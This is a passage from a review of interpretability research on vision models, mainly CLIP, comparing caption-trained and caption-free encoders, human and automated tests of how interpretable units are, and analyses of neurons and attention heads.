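Ghiasi and colleagues also found that width may matter. Within one transformer, neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch of the picture separately, were much easier to interpret than the vectors used for attention. The feed-forward layers have 3,072 neurons, while the attention vectors have only 768 entries. Ghiasi and colleagues suggested that the narrower vectors have to mix their features, much as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the feed-forward layers also differ in applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages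 features to stay on single neurons. Training on captions might therefore make CLIP's concepts abstract, while wide layers make them easier to interpret.

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also held the pictures fixed, training two copies of ViT-B/16 on the same 10 million images for the same number of passes. They trained one with CLIP's method, which learns from captions, and the other with DINO, which uses no captions and compares altered versions of the same picture. They then trained linear probes on both networks and connected each to a language model that answered questions about pictures.

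| Test | With captions (CLIP) | Without captions (DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Questions about text in pictures | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The networks are about equally good at ordinary classification, so the caption-trained one isn't simply stronger. Its biggest advantage is in recognizing car models, perhaps because web captions often name the model, which may not be clear from the picture alone.

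Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that only one of the networks treated as similar. CLIP's pairs tended to show the same type of object or the same written text in different styles, while DINO's tended to share colours or a visual style. With network size, pictures and training time all equal, training on captions led to more of the kind of abstraction that the 2021 study had found. However, the experiment compared whole image vectors, so it doesn't show whether training on captions makes single neurons respond to these subjects.

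*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar contrast after breaking activations down into many learned features. CLIP had one feature that responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. DINOv2, a later model trained without captions, had features for details such as crumpled metal but none that covered accidents in every style. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment, because DINOv2 was trained on different images from CLIP and a search can miss features.

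### Multimodal neurons in a language model

Captions might create abstract concepts in a vision network, or they might only connect it to concepts that language models form anyway. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that helps distinguish these possibilities. The system joins BEIT, an image encoder trained without language, to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. A single linear layer converts BEIT's output into inputs for GPT-J, and only this layer was trained on captioned images.

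To find the neurons in GPT-J that mattered for a caption, the researchers scored each neuron $k$ by

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the neuron's value before its nonlinear function and $y_c$ is the model's score for the word $c$. A neuron gets a high score if it has a large value and a small change in that value would strongly affect the word's score. The researchers then worked out which words each high-scoring neuron makes more likely. One neuron, for example, responds to the parts of a picture that show horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognizable English words.

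The linear layer didn't seem to do the translation itself. When the researchers matched its output to the nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary, those words described the picture no better than words obtained from random vectors. The neurons' words did better, scoring 23.4 on a standard measure of how well text fits a picture. The system's full captions scored 23.6, and words from neurons chosen for other pictures scored 21.7.

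Schwettmann and colleagues also switched neurons off. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the original caption word by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This is stronger evidence that the neurons matter than the pictures that activate them can provide.

GPT-J's weights were never trained on images, so its horse neuron must have learned its connection to horse words from text. This fits the idea that language supplies the abstract features and training on captions lets a vision model use them. But "multimodal neuron" means something different here. The horse neuron is inside a language model and turns visual information into words, whereas CLIP's Spider-Man neuron is inside an image encoder and responds to pictures of written words. The study also covered only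 one system, at one size.

*Better Together* (2025) suggests that a network may not need matched pictures and captions. The researchers trained a model on related images and text without specifying which image went with which text. Several neurons' responses to images and text were correlated, more strongly than those of any neuron in an untrained network, and the correlation grew during training. This shows that language can help even without captions, but because the model still learned from text, it doesn't show that a network can do without language.

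### Size and reading ability without captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues tested size directly by training vision transformers with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web pictures. They trained one series with captions, using CLIP's method, and the other without captions, using DINOv2's method. For each encoder, they then trained a copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about pictures from the encoder's output. The table shows average scores on four sets of questions about charts, documents and other text in pictures.

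| Parameters in the image encoder | Without captions | With captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 31.4 | 35.3 |

Each increase in size improved reading in the encoders trained without captions but made almost no difference in those trained with them. Even the smallest encoder trained with captions read better than the largest trained without. Longer training closed this gap. The caption-free encoder with 7 billion parameters scored 26.7 after seeing 1 billion pictures and 39.4 after 8 billion, or four passes through the collection.

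These gains depended on the training pictures. When Fan and colleagues trained caption-free encoders on ImageNet instead, the scores stayed between 20 and 21 as the encoders grew from 1 billion to 5 billion parameters. ImageNet pictures contain much less text than web pictures, so a bigger network had little opportunity to learn to recognize text.

The researchers then used a small model to pick out web pictures that contained text. Training only on these raised the reading score of the 2-billion-parameter encoder from 26.8 to 33.2. A stricter filter, which kept the 1.3% of pictures with charts, tables or documents, raised it to 40.4, above the caption-trained encoder of the same size. With that filter, the 1-billion-parameter encoder scored 34.5, higher than the 7-billion-parameter encoder trained on unfiltered pictures.

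However, an encoder can read text in these tests without representing what the words mean. It only has to pass on the shapes of the letters, and Llama can supply the meaning. The model that selected the pictures also processed language, so it gave some indirect help to the encoders trained on the filtered pictures.

Fan and colleagues came closer to testing meaning by measuring how well the encoders' similarity scores for pairs of pictures matched a language model's scores for the pictures' captions. The match improved slightly with more parameters and much more with longer training. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) compared how encoders represent the attributes of everyday objects. It also found that good models resemble one another to some degree, whether they learned from pictures alone or with language. Both results suggest that encoders can learn concepts like those in language without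 captions, though neither result concerns single neurons.

### Learning what words mean from pictures

In October 2026, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether encoders without caption training represent what written words mean. They wrote each of 1,481 words and names, along with 80 made-up words, on the same 96 photographs. For every picture they made a control in which a scrambled patch replaced the letters. They then calculated a direction for each word $w$:

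$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde w_s)\big] - m$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x_s \oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with the word $w$ on it, and $x_s \oplus \tilde w_s$ is the control. The last term, $m$, is the average difference over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting it removes whatever all written words have in common.

If an encoder represents meaning, the direction for "germany" should be close to the direction for "berlin", although the words look nothing alike. In DINOv3-H, a large encoder trained without captions, "berlin" was the nearest word to "germany". In DINOv2-G, an earlier model also trained without captions, the nearest words were "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken".

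The researchers also compared the written names of 200 ImageNet categories with photographs of those things. This comes close to testing whether an encoder connects the word "spider" to a spider, as CLIP's neuron does. The table shows how often the right capital was among the ten nearest words, and how often the right category was among the ten nearest of 1,000.

| Encoder | Capital found | Pictured category found |
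|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 0% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3-L | 12% | 12.0% |
| DINOv3-H | 60% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60% | 32.5% |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0% | 2.0% |
| DINOv2-G | 0% | 0.5% |
| CLIP-B | 55% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP2-B (also learned from captions) | 18% | 63.0% |
| Untrained network | 2% | 0.5% |

The first three rows are the best evidence that size can produce abstraction without captions. These encoders were all trained to imitate DINOv3-7B, and their scores on capitals rise from zero to about CLIP's level as they get bigger. DINOv3-H even scores higher than the much larger DINOv3-7B at connecting words to pictures, which Gjølbye and colleagues could not explain.

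Size isn't enough, however. Web-DINO-1B and DINOv2-G have a billion or more parameters but connect words to pictures about as badly as an untrained network. CLIP-B does this better than any of the caption-free encoders, although it is in the same size class as DINOv3-B, which does no better than chance. Captions therefore seem to make this kind of abstraction possible in a much smaller network.

The training pictures may matter too. DINOv3's came mainly from public Instagram posts, which often contain writing. An encoder might learn that "germany" and "berlin" belong together because they appear in the same pictures, much as a language model learns it from sentences. If so, DINOv3 also learned from language, in the form of pixels. Web-DINO-1B, the smallest model in Fan and colleagues' series, was also trained on web pictures containing plenty of text, but it was one of the worst at reading.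 Gjølbye and colleagues didn't test the 7-billion-parameter version, which would have helped to show whether a larger network could learn word meanings from the same pictures.

Gjølbye and colleagues also took ten encoders that had been trained without captions and trained them to match pictures to captions, using only pictures with no detected text. They then repeated the tests with four pictures per word. DINOv3-H found a word's synonym among the ten nearest words 11% of the time, up from about 2%, and grouped nouns by category better, but it became worse at finding capitals. The other nine barely changed. A modest amount of caption training may therefore bring out connections that a large encoder has already begun to form, while a smaller one may need something closer to CLIP's 400 million captions. The researchers measured directions across an encoder's whole output, so DINOv3-H might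 connect a written word to its subject without having a single neuron for it.

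## Experiments that measure interpretability across vision models

None of those experiments measured how well people can interpret individual neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did so in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image networks, two of them trained by CLIP's method. More than 1,900 people looked at pictures that activate a unit and predicted which of two new pictures would activate it more. The researchers found no gain in interpretability from more parameters or more training data. Their starting hypothesis, close to Olah's, was that both might make units easier to interpret, partly because a larger network has less need for superposition.

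### One trial of the forced-choice task

A participant sees twenty pictures. The nine on the right activate a unit strongly, and the nine on the left activate it least. Two query pictures are in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the pictures on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Suppose the pictures on the right all contain striped fabric and those on the left mostly show open sky. If the query images show a striped deckchair and a gull in flight, the participant should choose the deckchair. The participant doesn't have to name what the pictures share or know what a unit is.

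All the natural pictures came from ImageNet's training set. For each unit, the researchers ranked the pictures by activation and used the top 180 as references and the next 20 as queries. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking. In the standard test, both queries therefore come from the 200 most extreme pictures at their end of the ranking, which is about one in 6,400 of the training pictures. Each unit appeared in ten different trials, and three people answered each trial, which gave 30 answers per unit.

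A second version of the test used feature visualizations instead of natural reference pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues left the transformers out of this version because they distrusted the available method, developed by Ghiasi and colleagues. One step adds so much noise that the method amounts to a random search for activating pictures, and without that step the results were unintelligible. This calls for some caution about the visualizations behind the "morbidity" and "music" neurons in CLIP's transformers, though Ghiasi and colleagues also had example images as evidence.

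### The nine networks

The researchers chose networks that differ in several ways:

| What varies | Networks |
|---|---|
| Parameters | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data and captions | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B/32 and CLIP ViT-B/32 |
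| Training to resist tiny, misleading changes to a picture | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

The researchers tested 84 random units from each network, drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it. Drawing directly from all units would have favoured the later layers of convolutional networks, which have more units. They chose 84 based on a pilot study in which two networks differed by 10 percentage points, a gap they decided to treat as practically relevant.

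The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each answered 40 real trials and five obvious ones as attention checks. The researchers collected 133,310 responses and kept about 76,000 after excluding people who failed the checks, rushed, took very long breaks or took part twice.

### About 80% correct, whatever the network

With natural pictures as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

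None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-B, the newest designs, scored somewhat lower. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relation to their interpretability scores with natural images. With feature visualizations, every network scored lower, and the more accurate networks tended to do worse. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that networks whose classification decisions resemble people's were not easier to interpret.

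This result fits poorly with Olah's curve. Olah had placed GoogLeNet highest on the upward slope, but on this measure interpretability stops rising at GoogLeNet, even though several of the other networks are much more accurate.

The 80% accuracy also depended on very extreme pictures. The researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme queries and the same references. In the medium version, the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile, so it activated the unit more than 99% of ImageNet did but ranked around 12,800th instead of in the top 200. Accuracy dropped steeply for both networks, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With feature visualizations as references, a small increase in difficulty brought accuracy close to chance. Units that people interpreted well in the easy version were not reliably interpretable in the harder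 ones.

A unit's weaker activations might mean something different from its strongest ones, in which case the references would no longer help. The researchers looked at 15 units and found that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate group of strong responses, but those units came from GoogLeNet, and CLIP's may behave differently. CLIP's Africa neuron, for example, responds to people only at moderate activations, so someone who has seen nine flags as references has no reason to pick a portrait. Shifts like this may lower CLIP's scores on the harder tests, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because an ordinary ResNet-50 showed it too.

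### CLIP and the same designs trained on ImageNet

The two matched pairs are the best available test of whether CLIP's training makes units easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues say both CLIP networks were trained on 400 million captioned images from LAION, an open web collection, so these may not be the models that OpenAI trained.

ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The CLIP versions also scored around 80%, though the researchers only plotted those scores and did not list them. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports that, overall, neither the training method nor the size of the dataset significantly affected the interpretability of single units.

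The test could easily have missed a small effect. In the pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two networks with 84 units each is then

$$1.96 \times 0.15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{84}} \approx 0.045$$

or about 4.5 percentage points. The real bar was higher, because the researchers corrected for comparing every pair of networks, and nine networks make 36 pairs. So the result rules out a large average benefit from CLIP's training but not one of a few points in either direction.

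If varied training data helped as much here as in Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, this test should have detected the benefit.

### An automated version of the test

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly seven thousand units in GoogLeNet alone with human participants would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two pictures look, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. An earlier workshop version appeared as Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024), *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

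The program uses DreamSim, a similarity measure built from several vision networks and tuned to match people's judgements. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. For a query $q$, let $s(q,E)$ be its average similarity to the pictures in a set. The program calculates how much more each query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

$$\Delta_{+} = s(q^{+},E^{+}) - s(q^{+},E^{-}), \qquad \Delta_{-} = s(q^{-},E^{+}) - s(q^{-},E^{-})$$

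It then converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta_{+}-\Delta_{-})}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the program's confidence. The researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had already tested. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

Suppose the deckchair has an average similarity of 0.6 to the striped pictures and 0.3 to the skies, while the gull has 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\Delta_{+}$ is 0.3, $\Delta_{-}$ is −0.1 and their difference is 0.4. With $\alpha = 6$, the program gives the right answer a probability of 92%.

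The automated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores across the networks in the first study, and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human answers limits the correlation across units to 0.82. To test the scores' predictions on new units, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, people found the highest-scoring units easier than random units and the lowest-scoring units harder.

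The measure depends on visual resemblance, so it could give too low a score to a unit whose pictures share a subject but look different. The researchers published four examples of units that people interpreted better than the program predicted. One is in the last stage of CLIP ResNet-50, but a single example can't show that the program's scores are too low for CLIP in general.

### What 835 networks show

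Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel ran the program on more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest at 0.908. The most interpretable units were about equally easy to interpret in every network, and the networks differed mainly in how many units were almost impossible to interpret.

The study ranked the nine original networks by their average score over all units, their average score with less extreme queries (the 2nd and 98th percentiles), and the score that only the worst 5% of a network's units fall below. In this table, a rank of 1 means the network was the easiest to interpret.

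| Network | Average | Less extreme queries | Worst units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| WideResNet-50 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

On both averages, the CLIP-trained ResNet ranks above its ImageNet counterpart, while the CLIP-trained transformer ranks below its own. Ranks exaggerate small gaps, and there is only one pair of models for each design. Still, these averages cover nearly every unit, so chance in sampling 84 units can't explain the pattern. CLIP's training doesn't seem to affect readability the same way in every design.

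Across all 835 networks, the more accurate ones tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the curve predicts a positive correlation. Accuracy accounts for only a quarter to a third of the variation, and the drop in interpretability is small. CAFormer-B36 reaches 88% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69% for GoogLeNet, and still scores 0.864 for interpretability.

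Another automated comparison had partly different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scored common pretrained networks on measures such as "clarity", how easily a person can see what a unit's example pictures have in common, and checked the measures against people's judgements. Transformers usually scored low there too, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Among convolutional networks, then, whether interpretability rises or falls with size and accuracy may depend on the measure.

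A single network also became less interpretable as it improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored the interpretability of a ResNet-50 after each of 100 training passes through ImageNet. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to recognize, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

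If they are right, the forced-choice task measures something different from what Olah had in mind. His curve is about whether a network has formed the concepts its task requires, and a network that has seen each picture once has barely begun to form them. A unit that detects blue is very easy to read but not very abstract. So these results are good evidence that stronger vision networks don't have more readable units, but weaker evidence that they don't have better concepts.

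The study gives some support to the superposition explanation. Within a network, wider layers had higher scores. The correlation is 0.94 when the layers are averaged into five groups, but only 0.26 across individual layers. Wider layers also tend to come later, and later layers generally scored higher, so width may not be the cause.

### Right answers by elimination

A flaw in the forced-choice task affects comparisons between networks. A participant who sees that the gull matches the open skies on the left can choose the deckchair without noticing any stripes.

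Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

These baselines differ by more than the original scores, which were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and conclude that the order reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Participants achieved about 57% of the possible gain in both cases, so the two networks are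 tied by this measure.

The control experiment makes any ranking based on a few points unreliable, though it doesn't establish that transformers are easier to interpret than ResNets. The experiment didn't include either CLIP network, so nobody knows how much elimination contributed to their scores. The automated scores have the same problem, because the program also compares the queries with the weakly activating references.

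### How much the results count against CLIP

CLIP's person and region neurons are mostly in its last layers, while Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel sampled units from nearly the whole depth of each network. A ResNet-50 has more than 100 layers of the kinds they sampled, so a sample of 84 units would include, on average, less than one from the final layer that Goh and colleagues studied. An average over all layers could therefore hide an improvement in interpretability in the last layers.

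In both CLIP networks, later layers were significantly easier to interpret, with a rank correlation between depth and interpretability score of 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the transformer. In the versions trained on ImageNet, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.26, and neither was significant. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that training on very large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret and earlier layers harder.

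A rank correlation measures how consistently the scores rise with depth, not how high they end up. The data are public, so anyone can compare the late layers of CLIP ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 directly. But the data include only about 28 units from the final third of each network, so the margin of error would be about eight points. The automated scores cover far more units and would allow a more precise comparison.

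Sampling might also have favoured GoogLeNet. Its units came only from the last layer of each block, while the units from the other convolutional networks included some from normalization layers, which rescale the output of the previous layer. In the automated study, normalization layers were slightly harder to interpret than convolutional ones. But that study covered nearly all of GoogLeNet's layers, and GoogLeNet still ranked first for interpretability.

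Using ImageNet pictures creates a problem that no reanalysis can fix, because ImageNet has no category for Donald Trump, Australia or Christmas. The ImageNet pictures that most activate the Trump neuron might all show men in suits at microphones, and participants could match those perfectly without learning that the neuron responds to Trump. For another neuron, the top pictures might have nothing obvious in common because ImageNet lacks its real subject. The first case would make CLIP look more interpretable than it is, and the second less. Finding out which is more common would take new trials with pictures from the web.

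The 2023 study also can't show how interpretability changes as CLIP itself grows, because its two CLIP networks have different designs and are both among the smallest of their type. The 2024 study includes several larger CLIP-type models, such as versions of ViT-L/14, but these had been trained further on ImageNet, which may have changed their neurons. It doesn't include RN50x4 or any of OpenAI's larger ResNets.

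### Eighty per cent correct and 76% interpretable

The forced-choice score of about 80% is the share of answers that people got right on a task where guessing would give 50%, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of neurons that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable (76%). An average of 80% could mean that people understand 60% of units perfectly and guess on the rest, or that they partly understand every unit.

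The forced-choice task is stricter than the OpenAI team's approach in that participants had to predict a unit's response to new pictures and had no theory about the network to defend. It is also more lenient, because a polysemantic unit can get a perfect score. If the references show four snakes and five trumpets, and the query is a trumpet, the participant will choose correctly. The OpenAI team put such neurons in a separate group. The team also saw each neuron's top words, whereas a participant who saw only ImageNet pictures could rarely discover that a unit was multimodal.

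A fair comparison would test the same people on units from the last layers of CLIP and an ImageNet classifier. It would use pictures from the web and pictures of words, and ask people to predict unit responses of several strengths.

### A test of the last layer

Colin and colleagues carried out part of that comparison in 2026 on six vision transformers, using only the final layer that describes the picture. They studied directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in each network's activations, rather than single neurons. For each network, they chose the directions that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 ImageNet pictures.

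Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a direction, heatmaps showing where the direction responded in each picture, and a feature visualization. In one task, they clicked on where the direction should respond in a new picture. They could not answer by eliminating a wrong picture, and the researchers scaled the scores so that 50 is chance for every network. In the other task, participants wrote a short description. The researchers measured how well each description matched the parts of the pictures that activated the direction (chance is 0.19) and how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

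| Network | Training | Clicks | Description match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Pictures only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

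CLIP did worse than the ordinary classifier of the same size on all three measures. So even looking only at the last layer doesn't support the claim that CLIP is more interpretable, at least for transformers. Training on captions doesn't seem to be the reason, since the two networks trained only on images also did worse than the classifier.

The test favours the classifiers in some ways. They learned from ImageNet, and the researchers chose both the pictures and the directions with ImageNet in mind. The clicking task also suits concepts with a definite place in a picture, such as a wheel, better than concepts like "music" or "morning", which may not have one. Networks whose directions responded to small, confined areas did much better at clicking, with a rank correlation of 0.91. CLIP could therefore score lower because its concepts are abstract, even if people understood them perfectly.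 This is less of a problem for the written descriptions. There, CLIP was only slightly behind the classifiers in how well the descriptions matched the pictures, but people agreed with each other noticeably less.

Accuracy had no significant relation to any of the measures, but with six networks only a very strong relation would have been significant. The two ordinary classifiers give limited evidence about the effect of size. ViT-B/16 has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S/16. People clicked more accurately on the larger network's directions and agreed more about what they meant, but their descriptions matched the pictures no better. The other four networks are all about the size of ViT-B/16. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap between CLIP and ordinary classifiers would shrink or reverse in larger models.

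## How far CLIP's concepts lie in single neurons or in combinations

Colin and colleagues tested learned directions instead of single neurons. A network can store a concept as a pattern across many neurons, which a score for single neurons would miss. The 2021 research on CLIP had already found signs of concepts stored in single neurons and in combinations. A single neuron represented Donald Trump, jealousy appeared to be a sum of two neurons, and the researchers couldn't find San Francisco in the neurons, although the model recognized it.

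### Three neurons per category

Goh and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet that used only about three neurons per category. It kept roughly 3,000 weights, while an ordinary probe has about 2.56 million, one for each pairing of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4's final layer with the 1,000 categories. The right category was among the probe's five highest-scoring ones for 56.4% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

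In this probe, one neuron helps identify bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and storks, another helps identify guitars, violins and banjos, and a third helps identify huskies and border collies. These groups roughly follow ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, although CLIP never saw that hierarchy in training. An underwater neuron helps identify a set of water-related categories that the hierarchy doesn't group together.

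Single neurons carry a lot of information about broad categories but less about finer ones. A bird neuron, for example, doesn't distinguish a magpie from a jay. The sparse probe's top five guesses include the right category for only 56% of pictures, whereas RN50x4's top guess alone was right for 74.2% in the tests of typographic attacks. Much of the model's information about ImageNet's categories must therefore be in smaller contributions from many other neurons.

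### Emotions as sums of neurons

CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, but English has many more words for emotions. To see how the model handles the rest, Goh and colleagues used their approximate formula for how well a picture matches a caption. Its numerator can be written as a sum over neurons:

$$x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}} = \sum_k x_k\,(W x_{\text{text}})_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, and $(W x_{\text{text}})_k$ is that neuron's weight for the caption. Each caption therefore acts as a linear probe that needs no training. The formula ignores position. This is harmless if every part of the picture produces the same activations, because the attention-pooling layer then averages identical values.

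The researchers put each emotion word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling jealous", and calculated the weights. They then trained a sparse classifier to tell the emotions apart by their weights, and removed by hand some neurons that respond to fragments of text. The remaining neurons gave short sums:

| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | Success + grumpy |
| Bored | Relaxed + grumpy |
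| Intimate | Soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | Question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | Question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | Celebration + shock |

Some sums include neurons for objects or time periods, such as lightning in "powerful" and the years 2000 to 2012 in "embarrassed". Others reveal stereotypes that a list of neuron labels would not show: "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, and "confident" includes one for being overweight.

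In the blank-image test, raising a neuron's activation raised the score for an emotion word. This supports the formula, but the test covers only the top neuron in each sum. A test of the whole sum for jealousy would activate the "success" and "grumpy" neurons together and check whether the score for "jealous" rose more than the scores for "proud" and "angry".

The sums probably also make the model look simpler than it is, because a sparse classifier is designed to use few neurons and keeps only those that distinguish one emotion from the others. A neuron that contributes equally to every emotion word would never appear in the sums.

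Goh and colleagues found another sign that combinations of neurons carry meaning by adding and subtracting CLIP's vectors for pictures of written words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" sometimes gave the vector for "queen", if they first masked the neurons that detect spelling.

### The missing San Francisco neuron

The OpenAI researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it often recognized San Francisco, and sometimes even a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not seem to break down into neurons with sensible meanings, such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the model stores this information as a direction in the space of activations or as "some other more complex manifold", meaning a curved surface in that space.

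San Francisco is a harder case than jealousy, which anyone with good labels for the "success" and "grumpy" neurons can understand as a sum. Someone with a perfect label for every neuron might still not find the concept of San Francisco. The evidence is only an anecdote and an unsuccessful search, so a better search might have found the missing parts. Still, it gave researchers a reason to look for concepts in something other than neurons.

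### Attention heads described in words

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from CLIP's output and worked backwards. They studied three vision transformers from OpenCLIP. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so the final image vector is a sum:

$$M(I) = P z_0 + \sum_{l} P\,\mathrm{Att}_l(I) + \sum_{l} P\,\mathrm{FF}_l(I)$$

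Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $\mathrm{Att}_l$ and $\mathrm{FF}_l$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the matrix that maps the total into the space shared by images and captions. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Every term ends up in the shared space, so researchers can compare each one directly with captions.

The team replaced the feed-forward terms with their averages over ImageNet, which removes their image-specific contributions. Zero-shot accuracy fell slightly, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14. Only the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L/14, had much direct effect.

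To describe a head, the team used a greedy algorithm called TextSpan, which takes the head's outputs for many pictures and a pool of 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each description, it measures how much the match between the text and the head's output varies from picture to picture. It keeps the description with the most variation, removes that description's direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

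Sixty descriptions per head were enough to keep accuracy at 72.8%, even when everything outside these heads was fixed at its average. Many heads had a clear specialty. One head's top descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads dealt with colours, textures or the number of objects, and another's list included Seoul, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and the Arizona desert.

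That last head suggests how a transformer might represent San Francisco. A head's contribution is a list of hundreds of numbers, and a direction across those numbers can represent a place even if no single number does. However, the model that lacked a San Francisco neuron was a ResNet, and nobody has shown that ResNets and transformers represent cities in the same way.

The team also tested the labels by using them to correct a known error. In the Waterbirds dataset, some photographs show water birds against land or land birds against water, and models tend to classify the bird by its background. The researchers removed the heads they had labelled as location heads and measured accuracy on the group of pictures where the model did worst. They compared this with the best of five attempts at removing ten random heads.

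| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads beat the random control in all three models, so the labels describe something that affects the answer. The advantage was 5 points in the smallest model, 15 in the middle one and 6 in the largest, which gives no sign that head labels become steadily more useful as models grow.

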